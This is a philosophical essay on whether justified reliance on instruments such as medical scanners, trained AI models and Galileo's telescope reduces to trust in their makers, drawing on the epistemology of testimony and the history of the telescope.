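# Can reliance on an instrument be reduced to reliance on experts?

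## Instruments, experts and what a reduction would show

People get many of their beliefs from devices such as thermometers, blood tests, weather simulations and image classifiers, mostly without knowing how they work. Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, has a large literature on how one person can learn from another's word. On one view, this literature already covers devices, because anyone who believes a thermometer is really believing the people who designed, built and tested it. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a view of this kind as the accepted one among philosophers who study trust between scientists, and argues that some AI tools do not fit it.

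In an ordinary case, a nurse photographs a dark spot on a patient's forearm with a skin scanner, and the scanner's software displays the word "malignant" and a confidence score of 94%. The patient believes it and agrees to surgery. Medical ethicists call this epistemic dependence, and Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) discuss its moral side in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*. Whom or what has the patient believed? It could be the software, the nurse, the company's engineers, the pathologists whose diagnoses went into the software, or the regulator that approved it, among others. Of these people, only the nurse has seen the spot. If the patient is believing the engineers, the patient is believing them about something they never said.

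### The terms

An instrument is any device or procedure, physical or computational, whose output people use to form beliefs about something else. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede 2022) uses the word about as broadly, for thermometers, Geiger counters, computer simulations, statistical techniques and randomized trials. An output is what an instrument indicates on one occasion, such as 39.2 degrees, "malignant", or 12 millimetres of rain tomorrow. A person gives testimony by telling someone that something is so, as a basis for the hearer's belief. By this definition, a dermatologist who examines the spot and says "this is a melanoma" gives testimony, but the scanner does not, because it is not a person.

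Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will work. Trust, in the stricter sense, is an attitude towards someone who can bear responsibility. Koskinen distinguishes the two using the philosopher Annette Baier's test, which is that trust can be betrayed, while reliance can only be disappointed. A dermatologist who skips the examination and invents a diagnosis has betrayed the patient. A scanner with a fogged lens has not, although the person who should have cleaned the lens may have. But C. Thi Nguyen holds that a climber can trust a rope, in the sense of no longer questioning it, and Philip Nickel defends an account on which people can trust machines. Koskinen replies, plausibly, that what a user feels towards a device is separate from whether the user is justified in relying on it, which is what the reduction concerns.

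First-order reasons are the evidence and reasoning that bear directly on whether a claim is true. For the claim that the spot is malignant, they would include its ragged border, its growth since the spring and the cells on a pathologist's slide. Higher-order reasons are reasons to think that good first-order reasons exist, such as the dermatologist's training, the hospital's reputation or a second doctor's agreement. Patients usually have only higher-order reasons, and these are usually enough. Relying on them makes sense when the source is a person because, as Duede puts it, an expert's reliability is parasitic on the expert's having good reasons. Nobody supposes that a thermometer has reasons. So when a patient has higher-order reasons to believe an instrument, it is fair to ask who, if anyone, has the first-order reasons.

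A reliability claim states how often an instrument is right in a given kind of case. It usually comes from calibration, which means checking the instrument against known cases or other instruments. The kind of case matters a good deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the scanner flags 90% of malignant spots and 10% of harmless ones. In a specialist clinic where 30 spots in every 100 are malignant, it will flag 27 malignant spots and 7 harmless ones, so a flag is right about 79% of the time. In a screening programme where 10 spots in every 1,000 are malignant, it will flag 9 malignant spots and 99 harmless ones, so a flag is right about 8% of the time. An expert's claim that the scanner is reliable is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the setting and the patients.

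### Opacity, and how a trained model gets its behaviour

The standard definitions of opacity come from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning everything in it that matters to whether its result is right. An ear thermometer is opaque in this way to a parent who has never heard of infrared sensors. The parent could reduce or remove the opacity by reading the manual and a physics textbook.

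A process is essentially opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements. Humphreys's main example is computer simulation. A program that calculates how a storm will develop carries out so many operations, so fast, that Humphreys thinks no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand the run, and reading the manual does not change this.

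Under this definition, a single relevant gap in a user's knowledge makes a process opaque, so nearly every instrument is opaque to nearly everyone who uses it. Opacity is also relative to the person. Humphreys observes that a step in a mathematical proof may be part of the justification for one reader and too trivial to count for another. Opacity alone does not show that a user is wrong to rely on the output. Humphreys describes it as a long-standing issue whether users of an instrument need to know what happens between input and output at all. Duede points out that the opacity of a process stops mattering when someone can verify the output independently. For example, a pathologist who has the tissue under a microscope does not need to know anything about the scanner.

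The scanner's software is a trained model, which means its developers used machine learning to fit its behaviour to data instead of writing rules for it. They might start with 100,000 photographs of skin spots, each labelled with a pathologist's diagnosis. They choose a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, which turns a photograph into a score. At first the scores are worthless. A second function, the loss, measures how far the scores are from the diagnoses. Back-propagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. Duede's *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes this process as an automated search for a function that approximates the true function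 behind the data, assuming the network can represent the true function. The developers then test the model on photographs that were not used in training. No one writes down what makes a spot malignant at any stage, and developers who can inspect every weight generally cannot say what rule the weights implement.

### Three strengths of the reduction

The reduction is the thesis that whatever justifies relying on an instrument's output is ultimately whatever justifies believing the experts behind it. For this to be true, the user's justification has to depend on those experts. Their existence isn't enough, since every commercial scanner has engineers. One test is to imagine the experts discredited. If a patient learns that the company made up its test results, and has no other evidence that the scanner is reliable, the patient is no longer justified in relying on it. A nurse who has compared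 the scanner with biopsy results on 500 earlier patients could lose all trust in the company and still reasonably rely on the scanner.

How much the experts must be able to do is a further question, and the thesis comes in three strengths.

The vouching version is the most modest. It requires only that some expert can vouch that the instrument is reliable in cases of this kind. The expert need not have heard of this patient, and need not know how the instrument works, provided that someone has calibrated it properly. The expert supplies the reliability claim, and the patient or the nurse has to supply the facts that the scanner displayed "malignant" and that this spot is the kind of case the claim covers.

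A reasons version is more demanding. It requires that, for each particular output, some expert could give first-order reasons for it, though not necessarily the same expert each time, and nobody need actually have given them. How hard this condition is to meet depends greatly on what counts as a reason. If any good evidence for the claim counts, a pathologist with a biopsy needle can meet the condition for almost any skin spot, although a patient who has the pathologist's report no longer needs the scanner. Alternatively, the expert might have to retrace how the instrument arrived at its output and show that the process was sound. The difference is easy to overlook while an independent check is available, but it becomes pressing when a model predicts that a cancer will return within five years and the only independent check is to wait.

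On the answerability version, which involves trust in the strict sense, some expert can answer for the output if it is wrong. For Koskinen, this must be a person who understands how the instrument works and can for that reason take full responsibility for it, including for the value judgements in its design, such as how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed cancer. Paying for an error is not enough, since an insurer can do that without understanding anything about skin. Koskinen argues that no such person exists for essentially opaque AI tools. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that developers can bear epistemic responsibility for what their systems do even when the systems are opaque.

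Reliance on an instrument might reduce to reliance on experts under one version but not under another. The pathologist can give reasons about the spot without being answerable for the scanner, and a company director can be answerable for the scanner without having any reasons about the spot. An argument against the reasons version therefore does not refute the vouching version.

If the reduction held for some instrument, people could judge its outputs just by judging the people behind it, using their credentials, past record, conflicts of interest and what they stand to lose by being wrong. Philosophers would need no separate theory of instruments. If the reduction failed, that alone would not be a reason to stop using the instrument. The nurse with 500 biopsies has a justification that depends little on anyone's word about the scanner. Duede concludes that the familiar grounds for believing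 an instrument or an expert do not carry over to deep learning models in science. In Duede's view, either nothing beyond practical convenience supports belief in these models' reliability, or something philosophically new does, and Duede favours the latter. Duede's question about experts is not quite the reduction, however, because it is about whether a model is reliable in the way an expert is, whereas the reduction is about the people behind the model.

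### Hume, Reid and the older dispute

Philosophers of testimony already use "reduction" for a different question, which is whether the right to believe what people say rests entirely on observation and induction. David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), held that it does. He argued that people can discover a connection between two things, such as a report and the fact it describes, only by experiencing them together. A hearer's confidence can therefore come only from having observed that reports usually match the facts, and it should vary with that experience. Hume thought confidence should fall when witnesses contradict each other, are few, have an interest in what they affirm, hesitate, or insist too forcefully.

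Thomas Reid took the opposite side in 1764, in a passage reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*. He thought that human beings have a natural tendency to speak the truth and a matching disposition, the "principle of credulity", to believe what others tell them. He argued mainly from children. If belief in testimony came from experience, it would be weakest in small children and grow as they learned, but children believe nearly everything until experience teaches them to doubt. Reid added that most people could not find reasons to believe a thousandth part of what they hear. The observation about children is a good one, but it shows only that people are disposed to believe testimony, not that they have a right to. Reid's successors supply this step by claiming an entitlement, which is a right to believe something without having to be able to state one's reasons.

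Coady used the names "reductionism" and "anti-reductionism" for two approaches to testimony in 1973, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* notes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes their modern forms. Reductionists require a hearer to have positive reasons for thinking the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not themselves rest ultimately on testimony. Global reductionists want reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. The usual objection is that nobody can collect such reasons, because a hearer who turns to Bill to check Alice's statements must then turn to Carly to check Bill's, and the checking either runs in a circle or never ends. Local reductionists want reasons only about this speaker on this occasion. Those are easier to get, but local reductionists have trouble explaining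 why a traveller who asks a stranger for directions to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer. Anti-reductionists let hearers believe whatever they have no reason to doubt, and critics object that it would be foolish to believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website on those terms. The dispute remains open, and some philosophers combine the two approaches. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, has proposed that adults need positive reasons and young children do not.

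If Hume is right, the company's assurances support the patient's belief only so far as someone has observed that such assurances tend to be true. Reducing reliance on the scanner to reliance on its experts is then only an intermediate step, because the experts' word reduces in turn to a record of observed successes. There is also less reason to stop at the experts, because the scanner has its own record of the same general sort, and a patient with access to it could leave the experts out. In practice the patient has very little access to either record. The certificate on the clinic wall, the brochure and the regulator's approval are all testimony, so a strict reductionist cannot count them as the patient's ultimate reasons.

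If Reid is right instead, the experts' word carries some authority of its own, and the reduction could end with them. Reid had a separate principle, the "inductive principle", for what people learn from natural signs, such as that a certain degree of cold freezes water. People go wrong about natural signs only by misinterpreting them, but they can understand a speaker perfectly and still be deceived by a lie. Reid was not discussing instruments, but a thermometer reading looks like a natural sign and a manufacturer's guarantee looks like testimony. On this picture, reducing reliance on the reading to reliance on the guarantee would change the kind of justification involved, which it would not do for Hume. Neither philosopher's view settles whether the reduction is true.

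### One person's reliance and a community's

So far the question has been about one patient. The answer can be different when the question is about everyone who uses and maintains the scanner, as a group.

Individuals can form different beliefs from the same instrument's output. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, distinguish developers, end users, certifiers and the public. In their example, a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that the object ahead is a door beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful with the same output. Schmidt and Blatt infer that the relevant reliability is that of the whole process by which a particular person forms a belief, not just that of the computation. They think the best resource for most users is certification,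 which means relying on other people's assessment. The phrase "the experts behind it" can also be vague, because the robot's AI components may come from hundreds of developers, and the people who assemble it may know little about how carefully those developers tested their work.

A patient who relies on an instrument can defer to a doctor, the doctor to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer to a testing laboratory, in what the philosopher John Hardwig treated as a chain of authority. The community as a whole has no one else to defer to, so someone in it must have grounds beyond another person's word. The reduction can therefore hold for every patient and still leave open what justifies the people at the end of the chain. They need only a sound calibration on the vouching version, but first-order reasons for the output itself on the reasons version.

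Opacity divides in a similar way. Koskinen notes that the ordinary, curable kind does not threaten the accepted view, because someone in the research group or the wider community knows the relevant facts about the instrument and the user can trust that person. The knowledge may also be divided among several people. Forty scientists may run a detector that none of them fully understands, though each part is familiar to at least one of them. Humphreys sees a parallel between this division of labour and computer simulation, but holds that the opacity has very different sources. The scientists running the detector collectively have the relevant knowledge, whereas a simulation includes steps that nobody has examined, and adding more scientists would not in practice change that.

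## The case that trusting an instrument means trusting its makers

When forty scientists run a detector, each believes its results partly because of what the other thirty-nine know. The argument for the reduction extends this kind of dependence between people to instruments. Hardwig (1985) developed the account of dependence between people in *Epistemic Dependence*, which Koskinen credits with starting the current debate about trust in science.

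### How one person's evidence can support another's belief

Suppose that A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig holds that B then has good reasons to believe the claim too, even if B has never looked into the matter, could not learn how to, and could neither judge nor understand A's evidence. People in any complex culture hold a great many beliefs in this way. If all such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture came to know more.

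B's reasons are higher-order, and Hardwig denies that they are evidence for the claim. He argues that the case for the claim gets no stronger when B finds out about A. In his view, a sound chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence, because nobody can establish a truth by finding out what other people believe about it.

The reduction needs only Hardwig's point about the chain, which is more convincing than his point about evidence. Learning that an expert has evidence for a claim surely gives someone who knew nothing about it a reason to think it more likely. Hardwig anticipates this objection in a footnote and answers that it matters little whether we call the layperson's reasons "evidence", as long as they depend on the expert's reasons. He also grants that the layperson can have good reasons to believe the expert even when the expert has none for the claim.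 A careful patient who falls for a fraud has behaved rationally, even though the chain is unsound.

On this view, a rational layperson usually defers to the expert. The main exceptions arise when the layperson distrusts the expert personally, for instance because they suspect the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig remarks that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test the arguments themselves.

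Experts are laypeople about most things, including much of their own field. Hardwig's example is a physics paper on charmed particles with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. One of the five groups that analysed the data spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of it. Many of the authors did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Neither they nor the theorists who would use the result were competent to design, build and maintain the equipment, so even the people best placed to interpret the output had to take the instrument largely on trust.

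A chain like this does not end with a single person. One scientist may have evidence for m and another for n. A third takes m from a colleague and works out that o follows, and a fourth combines n and o to reach the result without being able to check either. Hardwig says that either the fourth scientist knows the result "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the group knows it, and he leaves the choice to the reader. In a 1991 paper that Koskinen quotes, Hardwig called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

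Other philosophers think this understates the evidence each person has. *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, by Miller and Freiman, summarises objections from Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman that people normally have indirect evidence. Several informants may confirm the same report, and a hearer may know something about an informant's sincerity or about how often a group of experts has predicted correctly. Miller replied in 2015 by comparing two cases in which a scientist believes a colleague on equally good signs of trustworthiness. The colleague has proper evidence in one case and defective evidence in the other, and the scientist gains knowledge only in the first. Since the scientist has the same evidence in both cases, the difference must lie in the colleague's evidence.

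The reply applies fairly well to instruments. Two scanners might have identical certificates, one backed by real tests and the other by invented ones. A patient seems to learn something from the properly tested scanner that they cannot learn from the other. This supports the reduction, though perhaps less than it appears to, because a scanner with invented tests will often also be a worse scanner, which might explain the difference.

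Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, disputes that scientists have to trust each other. On Machery's definitions, a scientist who trusts a colleague's report assumes that the colleague has good reasons for it, while a scientist who relies on the report assumes only that the colleague is able to have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies in this weak sense on a hitter such as Ty Cobb, who failed more often than he succeeded, with a career average of .366. If this is enough for science, the answerability version loses some of its support, since a colleague can try hard out of pure self-interest. But people who merely rely on a report, in Machery's sense, believe only that it might be true, and a patient deciding about surgery would want more than that. And because a scanner does not try to do anything, this kind of reliance could apply only to its makers.

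### The argument for instruments

Hardwig was writing about people. To reach the patient with the dark spot takes a further argument, which might go as follows.

1. The word "malignant" on the screen gives the patient a reason to believe that the spot is malignant only if the patient has a reason to believe that the scanner is usually right about such spots.
2. The patient has not tested the scanner and cannot, so this reason has to come from other people.
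3. Those people may be relying on others in turn, but the chain must end with someone who has evidence that the scanner is usually right.
4. The people who have this evidence are the ones who designed, built and tested the scanner.
5. So if the patient is justified in believing the output, it is because the patient is justified in believing them.

The argument works for many patients. It does not apply to the nurse who has compared the scanner's results with 500 biopsies, because step 2 is false of the nurse. Step 4 is false if a hospital tested the scanner properly and the company never did.

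In Hardwig's original case, A has evidence for the claim that B believes, but the engineers have evidence only that the scanner is usually right, and none about this patient's forearm. The scanner case is closer to that of the physics paper, in which someone combines claims from different colleagues. The engineers contribute only the reliability claim, and nobody needs first-order reasons about the spot. The argument therefore supports the vouching version of the reduction but not the reasons version.

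### What users may expect of makers

Many users of an instrument have never been told that it works, though step 2 makes it sound as if somebody must have told the patient this about the scanner. *Epistemically engineered environments* (Goldberg 2017) accounts for these users' position without assuming that anyone told them. In a passage that Koskinen quotes, Goldberg describes an instrument as "the designed product of a good deal of epistemic work by others". Social practices govern this work, and their norms require, for example, that an instrument be reliable and that users be able to interpret it. The norms entitle users to expect certain things of designers and manufacturers, just as patients are entitled to expect a doctor to keep up with medicine. If an innovation changes how people should use a familiar instrument, they are entitled to expect that someone will tell them.

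A person who knows how such practices generally work can infer that the makers of this scanner probably followed the norms. Goldberg compares this with knowing that people who give directions are usually reliable and that used-car salespeople are not. The user's reason is still about people, as the reduction requires, but it is about people of a certain kind. It rests on experience of how they behave, the sort of support Hume demanded for testimony.

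The expectations can also undermine the user's justification, as Goldberg argues with an example from Bertrand Russell. Someone sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two. It is two, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Philosophers usually treat this as a Gettier case, meaning a belief that is true and justified but too lucky to be knowledge. Goldberg thinks this depends on how people are entitled to expect clocks to be maintained. If users are entitled to expect that someone will check a clock for stoppage, then a stopped clock means that someone has let the user down, and this failure can defeat the user's justification. The belief is then unjustified, so it is not a Gettier case. If no practice of maintenance exists, nobody has failed to do anything, so the justification survives and the example is a Gettier case. People might be entitled to expect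 maintenance of a station clock but not of a clock in a junk-shop window.

Goldberg concludes that the fact that an instrument was unreliable on some occasion does not show whether the person who relied on it was justified. That depends on whether the fault reflects a failure by the designers and manufacturers to do what the user was entitled to expect of them.

Goldberg's claim that a maker's negligence can remove a user's justification is a strong one, because the user may not suspect any failure. It implies that two travellers can read two stopped clocks with equal care and differ in justification because of what a stationmaster neglected to do that morning. Hardwig, who allows that a careful person can be both rational and misled, would presumably count both travellers as rational. Anyone who thinks that justification depends only on the believer's evidence will agree with him. Even if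 Goldberg is right, it doesn't follow that a maker's diligence supplies the justification. Suppose the scanner gives the nurse a wrong result because of a flaw that the company should have caught. Goldberg's account seems to imply that the nurse's justification is defeated, but it still came from the 500 biopsies.

Goldberg (2012), in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, defends treating belief in an instrument differently from belief in a speaker. When a hearer believes a speaker, the process that produces the belief extends into the speaker, so anyone who assesses the belief has to look at how both people arrived at it. Goldberg rejects this model for beliefs that people get from a mere mechanism such as a clock. Grindrod (2019), in *Computational beliefs*, quotes an earlier statement of the reason, which is that rational beings have some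 control over how they fit their beliefs to the evidence and can do it responsibly or irresponsibly, whereas an instrument operates according to the laws of nature.

So the patient depends on the engineers without taking their word about the spot. *Towards informational social epistemology* (Dixon 2025) calls this design-dependence, but objects to the conclusion that only designers and manufacturers are responsible. Dixon argues that technologies such as search engines affect what people know so much that people should hold the technologies themselves accountable, though not responsible or blameworthy. In practice, this means evaluating a search engine's results and improving it when they are poor. That is sensible, but people do the evaluating and improving, and Dixon accepts that technologies are extensions of systems that people design. The justification for relying on a technology therefore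 still seems to come mostly from people.

### The accepted view

Philosophers who write about trust in science have often said little about instruments, so Koskinen reconstructs their view. On this view, a scientist may use an instrument that is opaque to them as long as somebody trustworthy understands how it works and takes responsibility for it. The usual comparison is with a bridge. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers and builders and, Miller and Freiman add, whoever maintains it.

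On this view, an instrument's makers must take responsibility for it as well as understand it, because its design involves value judgements. Grindrod discusses a 2002 system that used neural networks to identify cancer in lung biopsies. Its builders made missed cancers highly improbable and took much less precaution against false alarms. The choice was reasonable, since a missed cancer is usually worse, but patients whose biopsies come back positive bear the consequences. A patient could learn from a table of error rates how the builders had made the trade-off. Whether the trade-off was acceptable is a separate question, and on the accepted view it calls for trust in the strict sense.

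This trust is supposed to be well founded. According to Koskinen, scientists train newcomers, review each other's papers and document their procedures so that others can check them later, although scientists must then trust the reviewers. Ronald Giere, whom Koskinen also discusses, made a similar point about the Hubble Space Telescope. It is part of a system of many people and machines, and one can usually tell which people are doing their jobs well and which equipment is working properly.

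Finding a responsible person can be difficult even where instruments are not the issue. Miller and Freiman report that in research spread across many countries and companies, especially on drugs, it is increasingly impossible to identify anyone who can take responsibility for the outcome of a trial. If the accepted view requires one person who understands everything and answers for all of it, much ordinary science already fails to meet that requirement. The view is more plausible if several people can share the role, each answering for a part. That would not resolve Koskinen's own worry that nobody can fill the role at all for some AI tools.

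### Sosa's comparison and a reply

Sosa (2006), in *Knowledge*, understands the knowledge that comes from both people and instruments in terms of reliability, rather than tracing the authority of instruments back to people. In a passage that Grindrod quotes, Sosa treats an instrument's output as reliable only if the instrument, given how it is built and where it is placed, would not easily present a falsehood in the field concerned. For the scanner, the field might be spots on adult skin, how it is built would include the sensor and the software, and where it is placed would include the light in the room. Sosa adds that people may by default accept what their senses present, but need a rational basis for accepting what an instrument presents.

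If this is right, the reduction is much less interesting. The patient believes the engineers because they are seldom wrong about scanners, and could just as well rely on the scanner's readings directly, since those are seldom wrong about spots. The engineers would matter only as a convenient source of information about the scanner's reliability.

In a 2014 reply to Sosa, Stephen Wright argued that people can take attitudes towards other people that they cannot coherently take towards instruments. Wright concluded that testimony can provide a kind of justification that instruments cannot, and that reliability does not completely explain this justification. Feeling betrayed would be an obvious example of such an attitude, but it is less clear how it bears on justification, since being able to feel betrayed by a dermatologist does not in itself give a patient a better reason to believe the dermatologist.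 Goldberg's point about responsibility may help, because a hearer can expect a speaker to have formed beliefs with care and cannot expect this of a clock.

Wright's conclusion would save testimony from Sosa's comparison, but it does little to support the reduction. The engineers have testified that the scanner is reliable in general. If their testimony has a special authority, it attaches to that claim, and the patient must still reach "malignant" by inference. A defender of the reduction could try to avoid this inference by counting the output itself as a sort of testimony. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, discuss quasi-testimony, which allows that devices can testify under some conditions while acknowledging that they differ from people. But if the scanner itself quasi-testifies, the patient has less need of the engineers' testimony.

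### When the maker's word is one route among several

Grindrod looks more closely at the inference behind beliefs that people get from apps built on learning algorithms, such as a driver's belief, from Google Maps, that there is a traffic jam on the King's Road. Seeing the phone justifies the driver only in believing that the app is displaying a warning. To conclude that there is a jam, the driver also needs grounds for thinking that the app is reliable, and Grindrod describes several. The driver may have used the app a few times and found it right. Google may advertise that it is 98% accurate, or a friend may recommend it. The driver may also reason that a company would not have released the app unless it worked, although this is shakier when it is unclear where the app came from. Grindrod is describing what justifies the belief, so drivers do not have to go through this reasoning on every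 journey.

Grindrod calls this position reductionism, as the word is used in the debate about testimony, because the user always needs positive reasons. Tyler Burge has argued that hearers are entitled to believe what others tell them, because something presented as true presumably comes from a rational source. Grindrod replies that apps are not rational members of a community, so the presumption does not straightforwardly extend to them. Grindrod's reductionism differs from the reduction to experts and partly undermines it, since only some of the ways to form a belief about an instrument's reliability depend on its makers.

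Grindrod also thinks that reliability is easier to establish for apps than for speakers, because apps behave more consistently and have no intention to mislead. But their consistency is easy to overstate, because a company can replace an app's software overnight, and the driver's record of successes is then a record of the old version. The driver then depends on the company at least to announce changes that matter, which Goldberg says users are entitled to expect.

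Grindrod supports the demand for positive reasons by imagining an app that turns up on the phone of an academic called Bertrand. It displays messages about whether people have read his journal articles and whether they enjoyed them. Nothing explains how the app works or how accurate it is, and no well-known company appears to have made it. Grindrod holds that Bertrand has no default justification for believing the messages, and this seems right.

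Bertrand could have good reason to believe the app without trusting its maker. Suppose he asks thirty colleagues whether they have read a certain article and what they thought of it, and the app turns out to have been right about all thirty. He now has a decent reason to believe its next message about a colleague, though he knows no more than before about who made it. He has relied on his colleagues' testimony, but they are not the experts behind the app. At the start he lacked evidence that the app was reliable, and an instrument's maker is often the easiest source of such evidence.

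Grindrod still thinks that some responsibility is lost when an app replaces a person. If the driver asks a colleague about the King's Road and the colleague wrongly says that it is clear, the colleague can be blamed, whether for malice or error. If Google Maps gives the same wrong answer, no one is responsible for that answer, although the driver is responsible in both cases for having chosen the source. Grindrod calls this an epistemic responsibility gap, by analogy with a moral gap that Andreas Matthias described in 2004. Matthias argued that people are morally responsible for what an instrument does only if they control it, and that often nobody directly controls the decisions of a learning algorithm.

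Part of this gap is much older than learning algorithms. When a thermometer reads 39.2 degrees, nobody has asserted that the patient has a fever, and if the reading is wrong, nobody has failed in quite the way the colleague did. The makers are responsible for the thermometer in general. According to Grindrod, learning algorithms are new in that their users have neither their own understanding nor an expert's to fall back on. By contrast, a person who knows why mercury rises can take responsibility for using a mercury thermometer, and a person who does not understand satellite navigation can turn to someone who does when it goes wrong.

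### What the chain needs

The makers can justify a user's belief only if one of them, or several together, know enough about the instrument. On the accepted view, someone must understand how it works. Hardwig's argument requires only that someone have the evidence, and for a reliability claim this could be a technician who has calibrated the instrument without understanding it.

The people with the knowledge also have to be honest, which users can rarely check. Hardwig observes that scientists do not normally repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it looks wrong. Michel Blais tried to explain honesty in science as the result of a repeated game in which researchers reward reliable colleagues and punish unreliable ones. Miller and Freiman object that some requests for information happen only once, that junior researchers cannot retaliate, and that, as Hardwig argued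 in 1991, institutions often fail to punish fraud. Patients are in an even weaker position, since most will never find out that a company lied. They depend on regulators and courts to deter lying. Philip Nickel's account of trust in technology therefore includes institutions. It counts sanctions for failure, and the reputations other people have staked on the product, as evidence for the user.

Finally, the knowledge has to reach the user. Susann Wagenknecht studied an interdisciplinary research team and found that its members judged one another partly by how they responded to questions, and also by formal signs such as affiliation with a prestigious institution. Patients mostly have only the formal signs, and Gloria Origgi points out, in work that Miller and Freiman discuss, that it is uncertain how closely these track reliability. Information can also be lost along the way. Suppose the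 engineers know that a flag from the scanner is right far less often in a screening programme than in a specialist clinic, but a nurse in the screening programme receives only a brochure stating that the scanner catches 90% of malignant spots. The nurse will greatly overestimate how likely a flag is to be right, even if everyone in the chain was competent and honest.

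## Instruments that were reliable before anyone could explain them

Koskinen describes an accepted view that people may rely on an instrument they do not understand because somebody trustworthy understands it. If that understanding were strictly required, hardly anyone should have relied on a telescope in 1610. But astronomers did, and they were right about the moons of Jupiter.

Duede makes this point with the early telescope. According to Duede, seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how their lenses magnified, and the optics of the time could not explain refraction, the bending of light as it passes from air into glass. Galileo still improved his telescopes. Historians' work supports this account for the telescope's first two or three years, but not for the rest of the century, and possibly not for Galileo himself.

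### What Galileo knew

Hans Lipperhey, a Dutch spectacle-maker, demonstrated a spyglass in The Hague in September 1608. It was a tube with a convex lens (the objective) at the far end and a concave lens (the eyepiece) at the eye. Galileo, then a professor of mathematics at Padua, built one in the summer of 1609. He said it took him a day, which is believable, since it required only two spectacle lenses and a cover over most of the front one (Albert van Helden, in van Helden, Dupré and colleagues, 2010, *The origins of the telescope*).

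A better telescope was much harder to make. Spectacle-makers could not supply the lenses, so Galileo ground his own. He shaped the concave ones with artillery balls and the convex ones with iron or stone bowls. Over about eight months he made 60 or more objectives, but only a handful were good enough to show what he had found in the sky. Giuseppe Molesini, writing in the same volume, reports that one surviving objective is almost optically perfect for use by eye. Galileo could pick out a good lens by looking through it, whether or not he knew why it was good.

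How much Galileo understood about the telescope is disputed. In *The Sidereal Messenger* (1610), he wrote that he had arrived at the instrument through deep study of refraction, and he promised to publish its complete theory later, but never did. *Galileo, Ignoramus* (2021) attributes this to his weakness in mathematics, and adds that he still thought we see by rays that leave the eye. His diagram of the telescope does show the rays going in that direction. But light follows the same path through a lens in both directions, so this mistake need not have spoiled his geometry.

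Zik and Hon (2017), in *History of science and science combined*, think Galileo understood something important about how the telescope magnifies. Their argument depends on focal length, the distance at which a convex lens brings parallel rays together, or from which a concave lens makes them appear to spread. A telescope with a convex objective and a concave eyepiece magnifies by the objective's focal length divided by the eyepiece's, and its length is roughly the difference between the two. Spectacle-makers assumed the objective did all the magnifying and the eyepiece only sharpened the picture. Anyone who followed them would have kept a standard 200 mm eyepiece and looked for objectives with longer and longer focal lengths. To magnify nine times, they would have needed an 1,800 mm objective and a tube 1.6 metres long.

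Antonio Priuli, a Venetian who looked through Galileo's nine-power telescope in August 1609, described a tube only about 60 cm long. Zik and Hon calculate that the telescope must have had an ordinary objective with a focal length of about 663 mm and an unusually strong eyepiece with a focal length of about 73 mm. They conclude that Galileo had most likely realised that the two lenses magnify as a system.

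This is good evidence that Galileo departed from the spectacle-makers' recipe, but weaker evidence that he had a theory, because someone who tried every available lens would also have found the strong eyepieces. Van Helden thinks that eyepieces of about 100 mm were already on sale. Zik and Hon themselves, in *Galileo knowledge of optics and the functioning of the telescope revised* (2013), called their earlier reconstruction of Galileo's theory speculative history.

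Duede cites Zik and Hon's 2017 paper, which supports the claim that scholars in general could not explain the spyglass. Its main conclusion is that Galileo was an exception. Even so, a theory that Galileo kept to himself could hardly have justified anyone else in relying on a telescope, unless they took his word that he had such a theory.

### From the bell tower to Jupiter

People could check the telescope without any theory of how it worked. On 21 August 1609 Galileo took a party of Venetians up the tower of St Mark's. According to Priuli, each of them clearly saw Marghera and Chioggia, a town at the far end of the lagoon. They knew what those places looked like and could go there by boat. *The Sidereal Messenger* also gives a test of magnification that requires no knowledge of optics. The user fixes two paper circles to a wall, one twenty times as wide as the other, then looks at the small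 circle through the telescope with one eye and at the large one with the other eye. If the two look equal, the telescope magnifies twenty times.

On 7 January 1610 Galileo saw three small stars beside Jupiter through his telescope. They changed places over the following nights, and on 13 January he counted four. In March he announced that they were moons. In April he stopped in Bologna, where his rival Giovanni Magini had invited guests to look through the telescope. Galileo recorded two moons on the first night and four on the second, but the guests said they saw none. Magini called the moons an optical illusion. His assistant Martin Horky wrote to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that the telescope did wonders on Earth but showed things in the sky that were not there.

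Van Helden attributes the failure to see the moons mainly to how hard the telescope was to use. A beginner saw the inside of a tube with a small bright window at the end. The field of view was at most about two-thirds as wide as the Moon, and it shifted whenever the eye moved. His explanation is plausible, though it would have been unconvincing if nobody else had ever seen the moons.

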